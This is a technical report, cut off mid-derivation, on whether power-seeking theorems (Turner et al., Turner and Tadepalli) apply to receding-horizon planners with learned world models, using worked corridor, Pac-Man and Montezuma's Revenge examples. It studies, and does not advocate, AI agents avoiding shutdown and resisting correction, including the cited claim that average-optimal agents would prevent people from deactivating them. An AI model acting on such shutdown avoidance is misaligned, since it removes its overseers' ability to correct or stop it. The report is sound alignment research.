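# Do power-seeking theorems apply to receding-horizon planners that use learned world models?

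## How a receding-horizon planner works, and why the theorems might not cover it

A receding-horizon planner is an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, executes the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this method model-predictive control (MPC). *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) traces the use of predictive models for making decisions to control theory in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the model as equations or built a simulator by hand. Many planners now use a world model instead, which is a function learned from data that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

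These planners matter for AI safety because Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The agent in the original theorems has access to the true environment and picks the best possible behaviour over the whole future. A receding-horizon planner uses a learned approximation of the environment to pick a decent plan for the next few steps, so it is not obvious that the theorems imply anything about it.

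### States, actions and rewards

Both agents fit into the same mathematical frame, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five main parts:

- a set of states the world can be in,
- a set of actions the agent can take,
- a transition function, which gives the next state (or the odds of each next state) for every state and action,
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to what the agent does or where it ends up,
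- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return of a policy is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

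The transition function and the reward function are separate, so a planner can keep the same dynamics and optimise a different reward function without any adaptation, as Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*. This gives the phrase "most reward functions" a fairly concrete meaning, because one can hold the world model fixed, change the reward function many times, and count how often the planner heads for the off state. The off state is an absorbing state (one the agent can never leave) that represents the agent having been shut down.

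A robot, though, gets camera images rather than the state of the world. So the planner first runs the image through an encoder, a neural network that compresses it into a vector called the latent state, and the world model makes its predictions in that compressed space. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system whose encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 192 numbers. Turner's original theorems concern the actual states of the environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing these with latent states, since the two need not correspond one to one.

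### The planning loop

LeWorldModel makes a good worked example, because its planner is about as simple as these things get. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state. It does the same to a picture of the goal.
2. The planner proposes 300 candidate action sequences at random.
3. The world model rolls each sequence forward. It predicts the latent state after the first action, feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and carries on to the planning horizon H, the number of steps ahead over which a plan is scored.
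4. The planner scores every sequence by the latent states it leads to.
5. The planner keeps the 30 best sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats, for up to 30 rounds on the hardest search setting and 10 on the others.
6. The robot executes the first part of the resulting plan, takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

Receding-horizon planners differ widely in how much of a plan they execute before planning again. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) executes a single action. LeWorldModel groups actions into blocks of five, plans five blocks ahead, and executes all 25 environment steps before replanning. In three of its four test environments, trials last at most 50 steps, so the agent plans at most twice. The hierarchical planner that *WARP-JEPA* (2026) builds on replans every two blocks, or 10 environment steps. An argument that relies on frequent replanning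 will therefore fit some of these planners much better than others.

Step 4 is where the objective comes in, and there are two common ways to write it. The first adds up rewards over the horizon:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h), \qquad s_{h+1} = f(s_h, a_h)$$

Here f is the world model, and s₀ is the current state or its latent representation. The formula looks like the return of an MDP with the tail cut off. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) say in *TD-MPC2* that a policy built this way is only locally optimal in time, and is neither guaranteed nor likely to solve the full problem. They therefore add a term γ^H V(s_H) to the score, where V(s_H) is a learned estimate of the return beyond the horizon, starting from the plan's final state. If V were perfect, the H-step problem would have the same best first action as the infinite one. In practice, V is another neural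 network with its own errors.

The second way uses no rewards. The planner takes the latent state that the world model predicts at the end of the plan, ẑ_H, and measures how far it lies from the latent state of the goal picture, z_g:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

A low cost means the plan should end in a scene that resembles the picture. Nothing that happens on the way there adds to the cost, at least in this plain form.

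### Two families of planner

The two objectives go with two families of systems.

One family of planners uses reward-free latent models. The model learns only how the world responds to actions, from recorded data that contains no rewards, and the user supplies the task afterwards as a goal image. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds such a planner on image features from an existing, frozen vision network and scores plans by the squared distance above. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and needs only 15 million parameters. V-JEPA 2 is much larger. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its action-conditioned predictor from less than 62 hours of robot video. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the robot data. It scores plans by absolute rather than squared differences between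 latent states, which serves the same purpose. *MemWM* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) adds a memory to the world model and keeps both the planning loop and the squared-distance cost.

The other family of planners learns the reward and the terminal value along with the dynamics. TD-MPC2 is the standard example. Hansen and colleagues ran it on 104 continuous-control tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and trained a single 317-million-parameter agent to perform 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, but lists robustness and deployment reliability as open problems. Its descendants keep the same structure. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) uses a default horizon of just three steps, with a learned terminal value to cover everything after that. Its planner was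 trained entirely in simulation and then aligned a wrench with a nut using a real industrial arm.

The difference between the families matters for whether the theorems apply. A TD-MPC2 agent has a reward function and an estimate of long-run reward, so it roughly resembles the agent in the theorems. A LeWorldModel agent plans 25 steps toward a goal image, and its objective does not include anything that happens after the 25th step.

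### Why anyone expects such planners to become powerful

Whether power-seeking theorems apply to these systems matters beyond tabletop robotics because Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has proposed this kind of architecture as a route to general machine intelligence. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions with a world model and chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost, at several levels of abstraction. He calls such systems objective-driven. The world model in his design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts latent states instead of reconstructing every pixel. LeCun also co-authored V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, which both descend from that paper.

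The programme is still a long way from its aim. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel, and name hierarchical world models as a way forward. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses such a hierarchy, in which an upper level plans coarsely and the latent states it predicts become subgoals for the level below. V-JEPA 2 had no upper level, so for pick-and-place tasks the experimenters supplied two intermediate images as well as the final one, and the planner worked towards each in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 time steps. It is also uncertain how much the world models have learned. LeCun and his colleagues warn in *stable-worldmodel* that a model can succeed on standard benchmarks and still get the underlying dynamics badly wrong.

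Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that LeCun's proposed design has an unsolved alignment problem. He argued that the agent plans towards whatever its built-in cost function favours, that nobody knows how to write a cost function that reliably produces good motives, and that an agent with bad motives would have the usual reasons to resist correction. LeCun responds to such worries by saying that designers can build fixed safety terms into the cost function.

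Byrnes's worry is an old one about goal-directed agents. Language models had made it seem less pressing to some people, since a system that predicts text is not obviously pursuing a goal. A planner that searches for low-cost futures clearly has a goal, in the minimal sense that matters here. But it takes a further argument to show that such a planner will avoid the off state, and Turner's theorems are the most precise version of that argument available.

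### The corridor example

The example below uses a small environment so that readers can check each step of the argument with exact numbers. The example and every number calculated from it are original to this report.

The agent starts at a fork. Going left takes it straight to the off state, and going right takes it into a corridor of four one-way cells. From the fourth cell, it chooses one of nine rooms. The rooms are absorbing too, so the agent stays in whichever one it enters. If it goes right, it reaches the fourth cell at step 4 and a room at step 5. There are 15 states, including the fork, and the agent can end up in only 10 of them, the off state and the nine rooms.

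Each state has a reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 before the agent starts and fixed from then on. The agent collects it on entering the state, and again at every further step it spends there. Write r for the reward of the off state, c₁ to c₄ for the rewards of the cells, and m for the highest reward among the nine rooms. Over the whole future, going left is worth

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

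and going right is worth

$$c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \gamma^3 c_4 + \frac{\gamma^4 m}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the draw gives the off state 0.6, the cells 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 in order, and the best room 0.95. With γ = 0.99, left is worth 60 and right about 93, so an optimal agent goes right. In the same world with the same rewards, a planner with a three-step horizon, no discounting inside the horizon and no terminal value scores left at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and right at 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.5, so it shuts itself down. With a five-step horizon, it scores left at 3.0 and right at 3.05, so it goes right.

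A single draw can't establish what happens in most draws. The example also leaves out complications, such as an operator who might press the switch whatever the agent does. But one side of the fork leads to many more final outcomes than the other, which is the one feature the theorems need.

### What separates the planner from the theorems

The horizon is the most visible difference between the two agents, and there are at least five more.

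An optimal agent finds the best of the nine rooms by definition, but a planner that samples a few hundred action sequences may miss it. The planner also carries out only the first moves of each plan before replanning, so its overall behaviour need not be the best by the standard of any one plan. Finally, Turner's original theorems depend on how many outcomes an agent can actually reach, whereas a planner compares the outcomes its model predicts, and a model trained on data with no shutdowns may have no off state.

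A claim about most reward functions covers every way of assigning rewards to states, including strange ones. Objectives built from goal images and fixed safety terms form a much narrower set, and the proportion of that set that favours the corridor could be quite different. In a hierarchical planner, the lower level gets a subgoal from the level above rather than an objective from a person, and the level above may already have chosen the right-hand side of the fork.

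## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued informally that capable agents would resist shutdown. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and keeps running, so agents with very different goals should have the same intermediate aims. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, among others, doubted this, arguing that a machine need not share the human drive for power.

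In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave an early mathematical version of the argument. They modelled a universe of separate regions and proved that an optimal agent will exploit a region it has no preferences about if the resources it gains there let it do better elsewhere.

Their theorems consider one utility function at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead held the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked how often it is optimal to keep options open. The final version appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

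### Options as vectors

Turner and colleagues start from an MDP with no reward function. It has finitely many states and actions, and its transitions may be random. Each policy then produces a visit distribution, a vector with one entry per state that records how much discounted time the agent spends there:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the starting state, and **e**_{s_t} is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the agent's state at time t and 0 everywhere else. The entries of the discounted sum of these vectors always add up to 1/(1 − γ).

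At the fork in the corridor example, the agent can choose among ten of these vectors. With γ = 0.99, each vector's entries sum to 100. Going left puts 1 on the fork and 99 on the off state. Going right puts 1 on the fork, slightly less than 1 on each of the four cells, and about 95.1 on the room the agent picks.

A policy's return is the dot product of its visit distribution and the reward vector. An optimal agent therefore picks the visit distribution with the largest dot product from a finite list. Changing the goal changes the reward vector but not the list.

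Some vectors on the list are never the unique best choice. Suppose an agent can stay forever in either of two rooms or alternate between them. Alternating earns a mixture of the two rewards, and staying in the better room earns at least as much. Turner and colleagues call such vectors dominated, and several of their theorems ignore them.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, which they write in capitals, takes the optimal value of a state and averages it over reward functions drawn from a distribution D:

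$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

V* is the return of the best policy from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total, which would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like an average reward per step.

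Their worked example uses independent uniform rewards, as the corridor does. An absorbing state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects the same reward forever and the mean reward is 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or leave for another state where it can also stay, has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws.

The example also contains a state whose neighbour the agent can visit but can't stay in. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. A high reward at the neighbour is worth less here because the agent can collect it only every other step.

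In the same calculation for the corridor, done for this report, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, and the fourth cell, which opens onto nine rooms, has 9/10, the expected maximum of nine uniform draws. The first cell has 0.5 + 0.4γ³, because three more cells of average reward lie between it and the rooms. That is about 0.89 at γ = 0.99 and 0.55 at γ = 0.5.

Each room has a POWER of 1/2, the same as the off state. An agent that goes right passes through states with many options but ends with none. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking, relative to another action, if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. They do not claim that the agent will keep that POWER.

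POWER also assumes that the agent can use every option it has, so it sometimes overstates what the agent can do in practice. For example, someone at a lottery counter has the "power" to pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a state that has an astronomical number of actions. One branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, and the other leads to three outcomes, two of which can each be reached by only a single action. The second branch has more POWER according to the formula, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it is better off in the first. They therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually produce.

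### Orbits, copies and "most"

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the off state, the off state has the highest POWER. To prove anything general, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare actions without choosing a particular distribution.

The theorems use permutations of reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling which states receive which rewards. In the 15-state corridor example, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of 15 members, one for each state that could receive the 1. A reward function with 15 different values has an orbit of 15 factorial members, or about 1.3 trillion.

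A statement holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if it wins or draws a count inside every orbit. For the fork, the count is

$$\#\{R'\text{ in the orbit: right strictly better}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\text{ in the orbit: left strictly better}\}.$$

Ties count for neither side. The inequality has to hold in each orbit separately, so a single exception is enough to break it. Because it covers every orbit, one can start from any reward function, such as one an engineer has written, and learn something about its permuted versions. Turner and colleagues state their results for orbits of whole distributions, and a single reward function is a special case. If a distribution treats all states alike, as the uniform one does, its orbit has only one member, and the result becomes the ordinary probability statement that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

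Proving such a statement requires a symmetry in the environment. One set of vectors contains a copy of another if swapping some state labels turns the second set into a subset of the first. Doing the swap twice must restore the original labels.

### Exact copies, at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 is the result that covers every discount rate γ. Suppose that the visit distributions available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left, and that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking the corresponding action. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions. If the agent can't return to the fork after going left, going right also tends to lead to more POWER.

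The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. Let R be a reward function under which left is strictly better, and let φ be the relabelling that carries the left-hand options into the right-hand ones. Applying φ to R lets the agent earn on the right everything it could have earned on the left. Each left-hand option is now worth only what its right-hand counterpart was worth under R, which was less than the best left-hand option was worth. Right is therefore strictly better under the permuted reward function. Because φ is its own inverse, no two reward functions share a partner, so those that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

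Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has an entrance and two further states on each side. The agent can settle in either of the two further states on the right, but in only one on the left. Each option on the left has a counterpart on the right, and the right has one additional option. Turner and colleagues also conclude from the proposition, more reassuringly, that a robot with a vase in its path should tend not to break it immediately, since that would remove options. The theorem concerns irreversible losses of options in general, including shutdown.

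Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the corridor. Going left gives a vector with two non-zero entries, for the fork and the off state, while every vector on the right has six. Relabelling can't change the number of non-zero entries, so no vector on the right is a copy of the left one.

In fact its conclusion is false there. A counterexample, original to this report, is a reward function that gives 1 to every state except one, which gets 0. Its orbit has 15 members, one for each state that can get the 0. If that state is one of the four cells, left is strictly better, because the agent avoids one bad step. If it is the off state, right is strictly better. If it is the fork or one of the rooms, the two actions tie. Left is therefore strictly better for four members of the orbit and right for one, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The reward function is peculiar, and left wins by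 at most one step's reward, but the example shows that the conclusion can fail without exact copies, and that a delay on one side of the fork is enough to break the symmetry.

### Average reward and the shutdown result

Theorem 6.13 gets round the delay by ignoring everything temporary. It concerns agents that maximise average reward over an infinite future, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. All that matters to such an agent is the share of its time that it spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares recurrent state distributions:

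$$\mathbf d^{\pi,s}=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

The corridor example has ten, one for the off state and one for each room. The fork and the four cells are not counted because the agent passes through each only once.

The theorem compares two sets of these distributions. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the remaining undominated distributions, then for most reward functions an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The swapping argument is the same as before, but the symmetry is much easier to find because the routes to the two sets no longer have to match.

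Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. If the agent could remain in a given state forever, and it can reach at least one other state where it could do the same, then average-optimal agents tend not to end up in the given state.

The corollary implies only that the agent tends not to stay in that state permanently, not that it avoids the state altogether. A robot, for example, can idle in the middle of a room for a while and then move on. But an agent can't leave the off state, so if it is going to end up anywhere else, it must never shut down. Turner and colleagues can therefore conclude from a result about where agents end up that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

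They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost is just to the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. If we keep the game's dynamics but ignore its scoring, most reward functions still make it average-optimal not to go left. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extend this to shutdown, writing that average-optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if physically possible. The mathematics covers only agents that have an available action that avoids the off state, and doesn't address how a real system would come to have one.

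Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ. An action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 therefore still does so when γ is close enough to 1, which matters because no real agent has a discount rate of exactly 1. They left the corresponding question about which action is optimal to future work.

For the corridor with uniform rewards one can simply calculate the answer. Multiply both returns by 1 − γ. Left is then worth r, the reward of the off state. Right is worth a weighted average of the four cells and the best room m:

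$$X=(1-\gamma)(c_1+\gamma c_2+\gamma^2c_3+\gamma^3c_4)+\gamma^4m$$

Since r is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that r falls below X is just the expected value of X. Each cell averages 0.5 and the best room averages 0.9, so

$$P(\text{right is optimal})=0.5+0.4\,\gamma^4.$$

| Discount rate γ | Chance that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 76.2% |
| 0.99 | 88.4% |
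| 0.999 | 89.8% |
| Average reward | 90% |

These figures are original to this report. The tendency to avoid the off state weakens smoothly as the agent becomes less patient, and it is nearly gone at γ = 0.5. An occasional orbit with a single zero still favours left at γ = 0.999, but such orbits contribute very little to the average.

### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that optimal agents can be more likely to go to a state with less POWER, so the claim in the paper's title does not follow simply from the idea that power helps with most goals. In their example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, both at a discount rate of 1. Yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3.

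A map constructed for this report gives the same four numbers. North leads to a garden, where the agent can stay forever or walk on to a hall. North-east leads directly to the hall. The hall opens onto two rooms, and the agent can stay forever in either. An agent in the garden can settle in three places, so its POWER is the expected maximum of three uniform draws, 3/4. An agent in the hall can settle in two, so its POWER is 2/3. The agent should go north if the garden is the best of the three places, which it is a third of the time. The other two-thirds of the time, the best place is one of the rooms, and the agent should go north-east because walking through the garden would delay its arrival.

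The garden offers every option that the hall does and one more, but the agent will end up using only one, and usually not the extra one. Another reason is that POWER is an average of values, so a large gain under a few reward functions can raise it a good deal. The probability of being optimal doesn't depend on the size of the gain, only on which action is best under each reward function.

POWER and average-optimality disagree here because both routes lead to the same rooms. Turner and colleagues show that when a fork's branches lead to entirely separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. The corridor example is a fork of this kind, but many real choices aren't, so the fact that an agent gains power by doing X doesn't by itself imply that most goals favour X.

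### Retargetable decision rules

The results above concern optimal agents, and a planner that samples a few hundred action sequences is not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument does not require optimality.

They use a reduced version of Pac-Man with three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that he picks the outcome with the highest utility. There are six possible orders:

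| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Outcome with the highest utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six rows and chooses the ghost in the first and fourth. Swapping the utilities of ghost and cherry turns the first row into the second, and swapping those of ghost and apple turns it into the third. The same two swaps turn the fourth row into the fifth and sixth. So each utility function that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, and no partner is shared.

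This argument requires only that Pac-Man's choice changes when the utilities change, so he doesn't have to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if permuting its objective turns every case in which it favours A into a case in which it favours B. To get a numerical result, they require n permutations that all do this, and the permuted objectives must be distinct and ones that the procedure could actually receive.

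Theorem 3.6 then follows by counting. Suppose that K objectives in some orbit make the procedure favour A. Each of them has n permuted versions that make it favour B. The versions are all different, so at least nK objectives in the orbit favour B. Turner and colleagues had wondered in the earlier paper whether a million symmetries would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and this theorem answers yes. Leaving ties aside, A wins in at most one case out of every n + 1. Ties satisfy "at least as likely to choose B", so B is at least as likely as A in a share of at least

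$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of every orbit. With two swaps this gives 2/3, which is exactly what the Pac-Man table shows.

The result fails without the condition that the versions be distinct. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule for the same three outcomes that chooses the ghost under three of six permutations. Two of its ghost-favouring objectives share a partner, so counting that partner twice would wrongly give a two-to-one majority when the split is even.

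Theorem A.13 establishes retargetability for a whole class of decision rules, so it doesn't have to be checked separately for each new agent. The class contains every rule whose chance of picking an outcome depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Let C be the full set of available outcomes, and suppose that B contains n copies of A, by way of swaps that leave C as a whole unchanged. Then, for any rule in the class, B is at least as likely as A to contain the chosen outcome in n/(n + 1) of every orbit. This holds because the rule doesn't depend on how outcomes are labelled. If two outcomes exchange both their names and their utilities, the rule's input is the same list of numbers, so its behaviour must be the same. The class includes agents that minimise utility and agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold.

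The theorem is so broad that even a rule that ignores utilities and picks a final outcome uniformly at random satisfies it. At the corridor's fork, that rule goes right nine times in ten whatever the reward function is. The 9/10 therefore measures how the outcomes divide between the two actions and isn't evidence of a motive.

Picking an outcome at random is also very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that chooses a random action at the fork goes left half the time, because it is choosing between two actions rather than ten outcomes. For this reason, they treat retargetability over final outcomes as the worrying kind, and they expect it to increase with competence. An agent that is too weak to reach an outcome can't be retargeted towards it. They support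 this expectation with an analysis of the game Montezuma's Revenge.

They also give an example of a rule that isn't retargetable. It always picks the ghost, so permuting the utilities doesn't change its choice. A machine with a hard-wired response to an off switch would likewise not be retargetable with respect to shutdown.

Another caveat in their paper is that, as Turner has argued, an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not end up pursuing the reward function it was trained on, so permuting the reward might not permute its goals in any simple way. This caveat applies less to a receding-horizon planner, which scores its candidate plans with an explicit objective every time it plans.

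### Nine copies in the corridor

The corridor example meets the conditions of Theorem 6.13. The smaller set contains one long-run outcome, the off state, and the larger set contains nine, the rooms. Swapping the off state with any one room turns the smaller set into a subset of the larger one. There are no other long-run outcomes, so the requirement that the two sets share no states with the rest holds automatically.

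Theorem 6.13 alone implies that going right wins or ties the count in every orbit. There are nine swaps, one for each room, and each leaves the other eight rooms where they were and the set of ten outcomes unchanged. So n = 9, and the quantitative results of Turner and Tadepalli give a stronger conclusion, that going right yields at least as much average reward as going left for at least 9/10 of every orbit.

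Two orbits, worked out for this report, show how tight the bound is. If all 15 states have different rewards, there are no ties, and right is strictly better in exactly nine tenths of the permutations, because the off state has the highest reward of the ten final states in the other tenth. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, right is strictly better in only 9 of the 15 permutations (60%). Left is better in 1, and the other 5 are ties because the fork or a cell has the reward of 1. Right is therefore at least as good in 14 of the 15. A planner might go either way in a tie, so the word "weakly" matters whenever an objective gives most states the same reward.

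### What the results assume

Turner and colleagues state that their results apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs and do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality, but they did not see how to extend the result to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent only partly observes. A robot with a camera faces roughly this kind of environment.

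Each difference between a receding-horizon planner and an optimal agent may violate an assumption behind the 9/10 figure. The figure requires that the agent cares only about long-run average reward, chooses by expected utilities alone and sticks to the policy it chose at the fork. The agent must also compare the ten outcomes that really exist, and its objective must cover all of them. Every permutation of that objective must be a possible objective too.

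Predicting what a particular planner will do also requires assuming that its objective is fairly typical of its orbit. The theorems give equal weight to every permutation, but designers usually try to write a good objective.

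## Scoring plans over a finite horizon

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might seem to have no reason to keep its options open, because its score leaves out any benefit of staying switched on that comes after the horizon. If so, the theorems would matter only for agents with long horizons, which would exclude most current planners.

A very short horizon can leave out everything that makes one branch of a decision attractive. But the theorems require only that one branch offer more outcomes than the other, and that can happen within a few steps.

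To see the effect of the horizon alone, suppose the planner has a perfect world model and checks every possible plan. The corridor calculations below are original to this report.

### The outcome set

A vector over states can represent a plan's result, much like the visit distributions in the original theorems. If the planner scores only the final state, the vector has a 1 for that state and 0 elsewhere. If the planner adds up rewards, each entry is the number of steps the agent spends in that state. Either way, the plan's score is again the dot product of this vector with the reward vector.

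The outcome set consists of these vectors for all plans available from the current state. The set is finite if the number of actions is finite, and an exact H-step planner chooses among plans using only their scores. Theorem A.13 covers every rule that chooses by expected utility alone, so it applies to this planner. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results hold for arbitrary vectors as well as for probabilities, so the vectors can contain step counts.

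The theorem also requires the right-hand outcomes to contain copies of the left-hand ones. Whether they do depends on the horizon and on how the planner scores a plan.

### Scoring only the final state

Suppose the planner scores a plan by the reward of the agent's state at step H. For H from 1 to 4, going left ends in the off state and going right ends in a corridor cell. The rewards of these two states are independent draws from the same distribution, so the planner goes right with probability 0.5. Within every orbit, exactly as many reward functions favour left as favour right, because swapping the two states' rewards turns each function that favours left into one that favours right, and vice versa.

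At H = 5, all nine rooms enter the outcome set at once. The planner now goes right unless the off state has a higher reward than every room. Each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability of going right jumps to 0.9 and stays there for every longer horizon. With nine swaps available, the theorem gives the matching bound of 9/10 for each orbit.

So a five-step planner of this kind avoids the off state slightly more often than an infinite-horizon agent with γ = 0.99, which avoids it 88.4% of the time. The five-step planner ignores the rewards collected in the corridor, while the infinite-horizon agent counts them and sometimes chooses the off state because they are too low.

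The extra options matter only if they appear before the plan ends. A robot that plans 25 steps ahead, as LeWorldModel does, would be on the 0.9 side of the jump only if staying switched on let it end up in new places within those 25 steps.

An old experiment in computer chess shows something similar. Beal and Smith (1994) made a chess program score positions with random numbers instead of a sensible evaluation. The program played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play rapidly became stronger as they made it look further ahead, even though the scores at the end of the search were still random.

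Levene and Fenner (2001) studied the combinatorics of this result in *The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees*. A simple calculation suggests why mobility, the number of moves a player has available, matters. If the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, a player choosing among k final positions can expect the best one to be worth k/(k + 1). If the opponent chooses, the expected value is 1/(k + 1). The search therefore tends to prefer lines that leave the program with many moves and its opponent with few, which is usually a good idea in chess.

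The theorems don't cover chess directly, because an opponent picks half the moves. But the experiment suggests that a fixed-depth search can favour keeping options open even when its objective is arbitrary.

### Montezuma's Revenge at step 1,000

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to a finite horizon in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room.

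Their hypothetical agent assigns a reward to every possible game screen and maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. An exhaustive search 1,000 steps deep could in principle find the best screen, but with the five actions in their description of the game, it would have to cover about 10^699 action sequences.

They divide the reachable screens into those that the agent can see only by leaving the first room and those that it can also see without leaving. The number of copies is then

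$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{number of screens that require leaving}}{\text{number of other screens}}\right\rfloor.$$

They don't calculate n but argue that it is large, because an agent that leaves the room can end up with more combinations of points and items, in more places. For most reward functions over screens, the agent therefore leaves.

An agent could also leave the room, come back, and end on a screen that it could have reached without leaving, but this case supports the paper's conclusion because the agent has still left the room. The main text describes the argument as semi-formal, and an appendix proves the result on the assumption that the game runs long enough for many screens to be reachable.

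Counting an agent's options gives opposite predictions depending on whether the agent scores actions or outcomes. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, the agent will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. An agent that scores only its first action has one way to climb down and four ways to do something else, so for most reward functions over actions it does something else and dies. An agent that scores the situation it ends up in much later tends to climb down, because surviving gives it more outcomes to choose from.

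They also consider a more realistic objective, which gives each of the four kinds of item a value and scores the final screen by the items in the agent's inventory. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. The key's value can be swapped with that of any of the other three items, so n = 3, and leaving is at least as likely as staying for at least three quarters of every orbit.

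Three quarters is still a majority, but it's much weaker than the result for arbitrary rewards over screens, even though the game and the horizon are the same. The result is weaker because an objective with four adjustable numbers treats most screens as equivalent, and the theorem can use only differences that change the objective's value.

Turner and Tadepalli then drop the assumption of exhaustive search. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever values the items have. They expect powerful planners to be retargetable, as long as the planners can reliably find high-scoring combinations of items.

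### Adding up rewards

Planners in the TD-MPC family add up rewards along the way, which breaks the symmetry just as discounting did. At H = 5, going left produces a vector whose only nonzero entry is a 5, because the agent spends all five steps in the off state. Going right produces a vector with five entries of 1, one for each of the four cells and the room it visits. Relabelling states cannot turn one vector into the other. At any horizon longer than one step, the right-hand side therefore contains no copy of the left, and Theorem A.13 does not apply to the fork.

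One can still calculate the probability directly. Divide the weight on each step's reward by the total, so that the weights sum to 1, and let W be the total weight on step 5 and everything after it. Going left is worth r. Going right is worth

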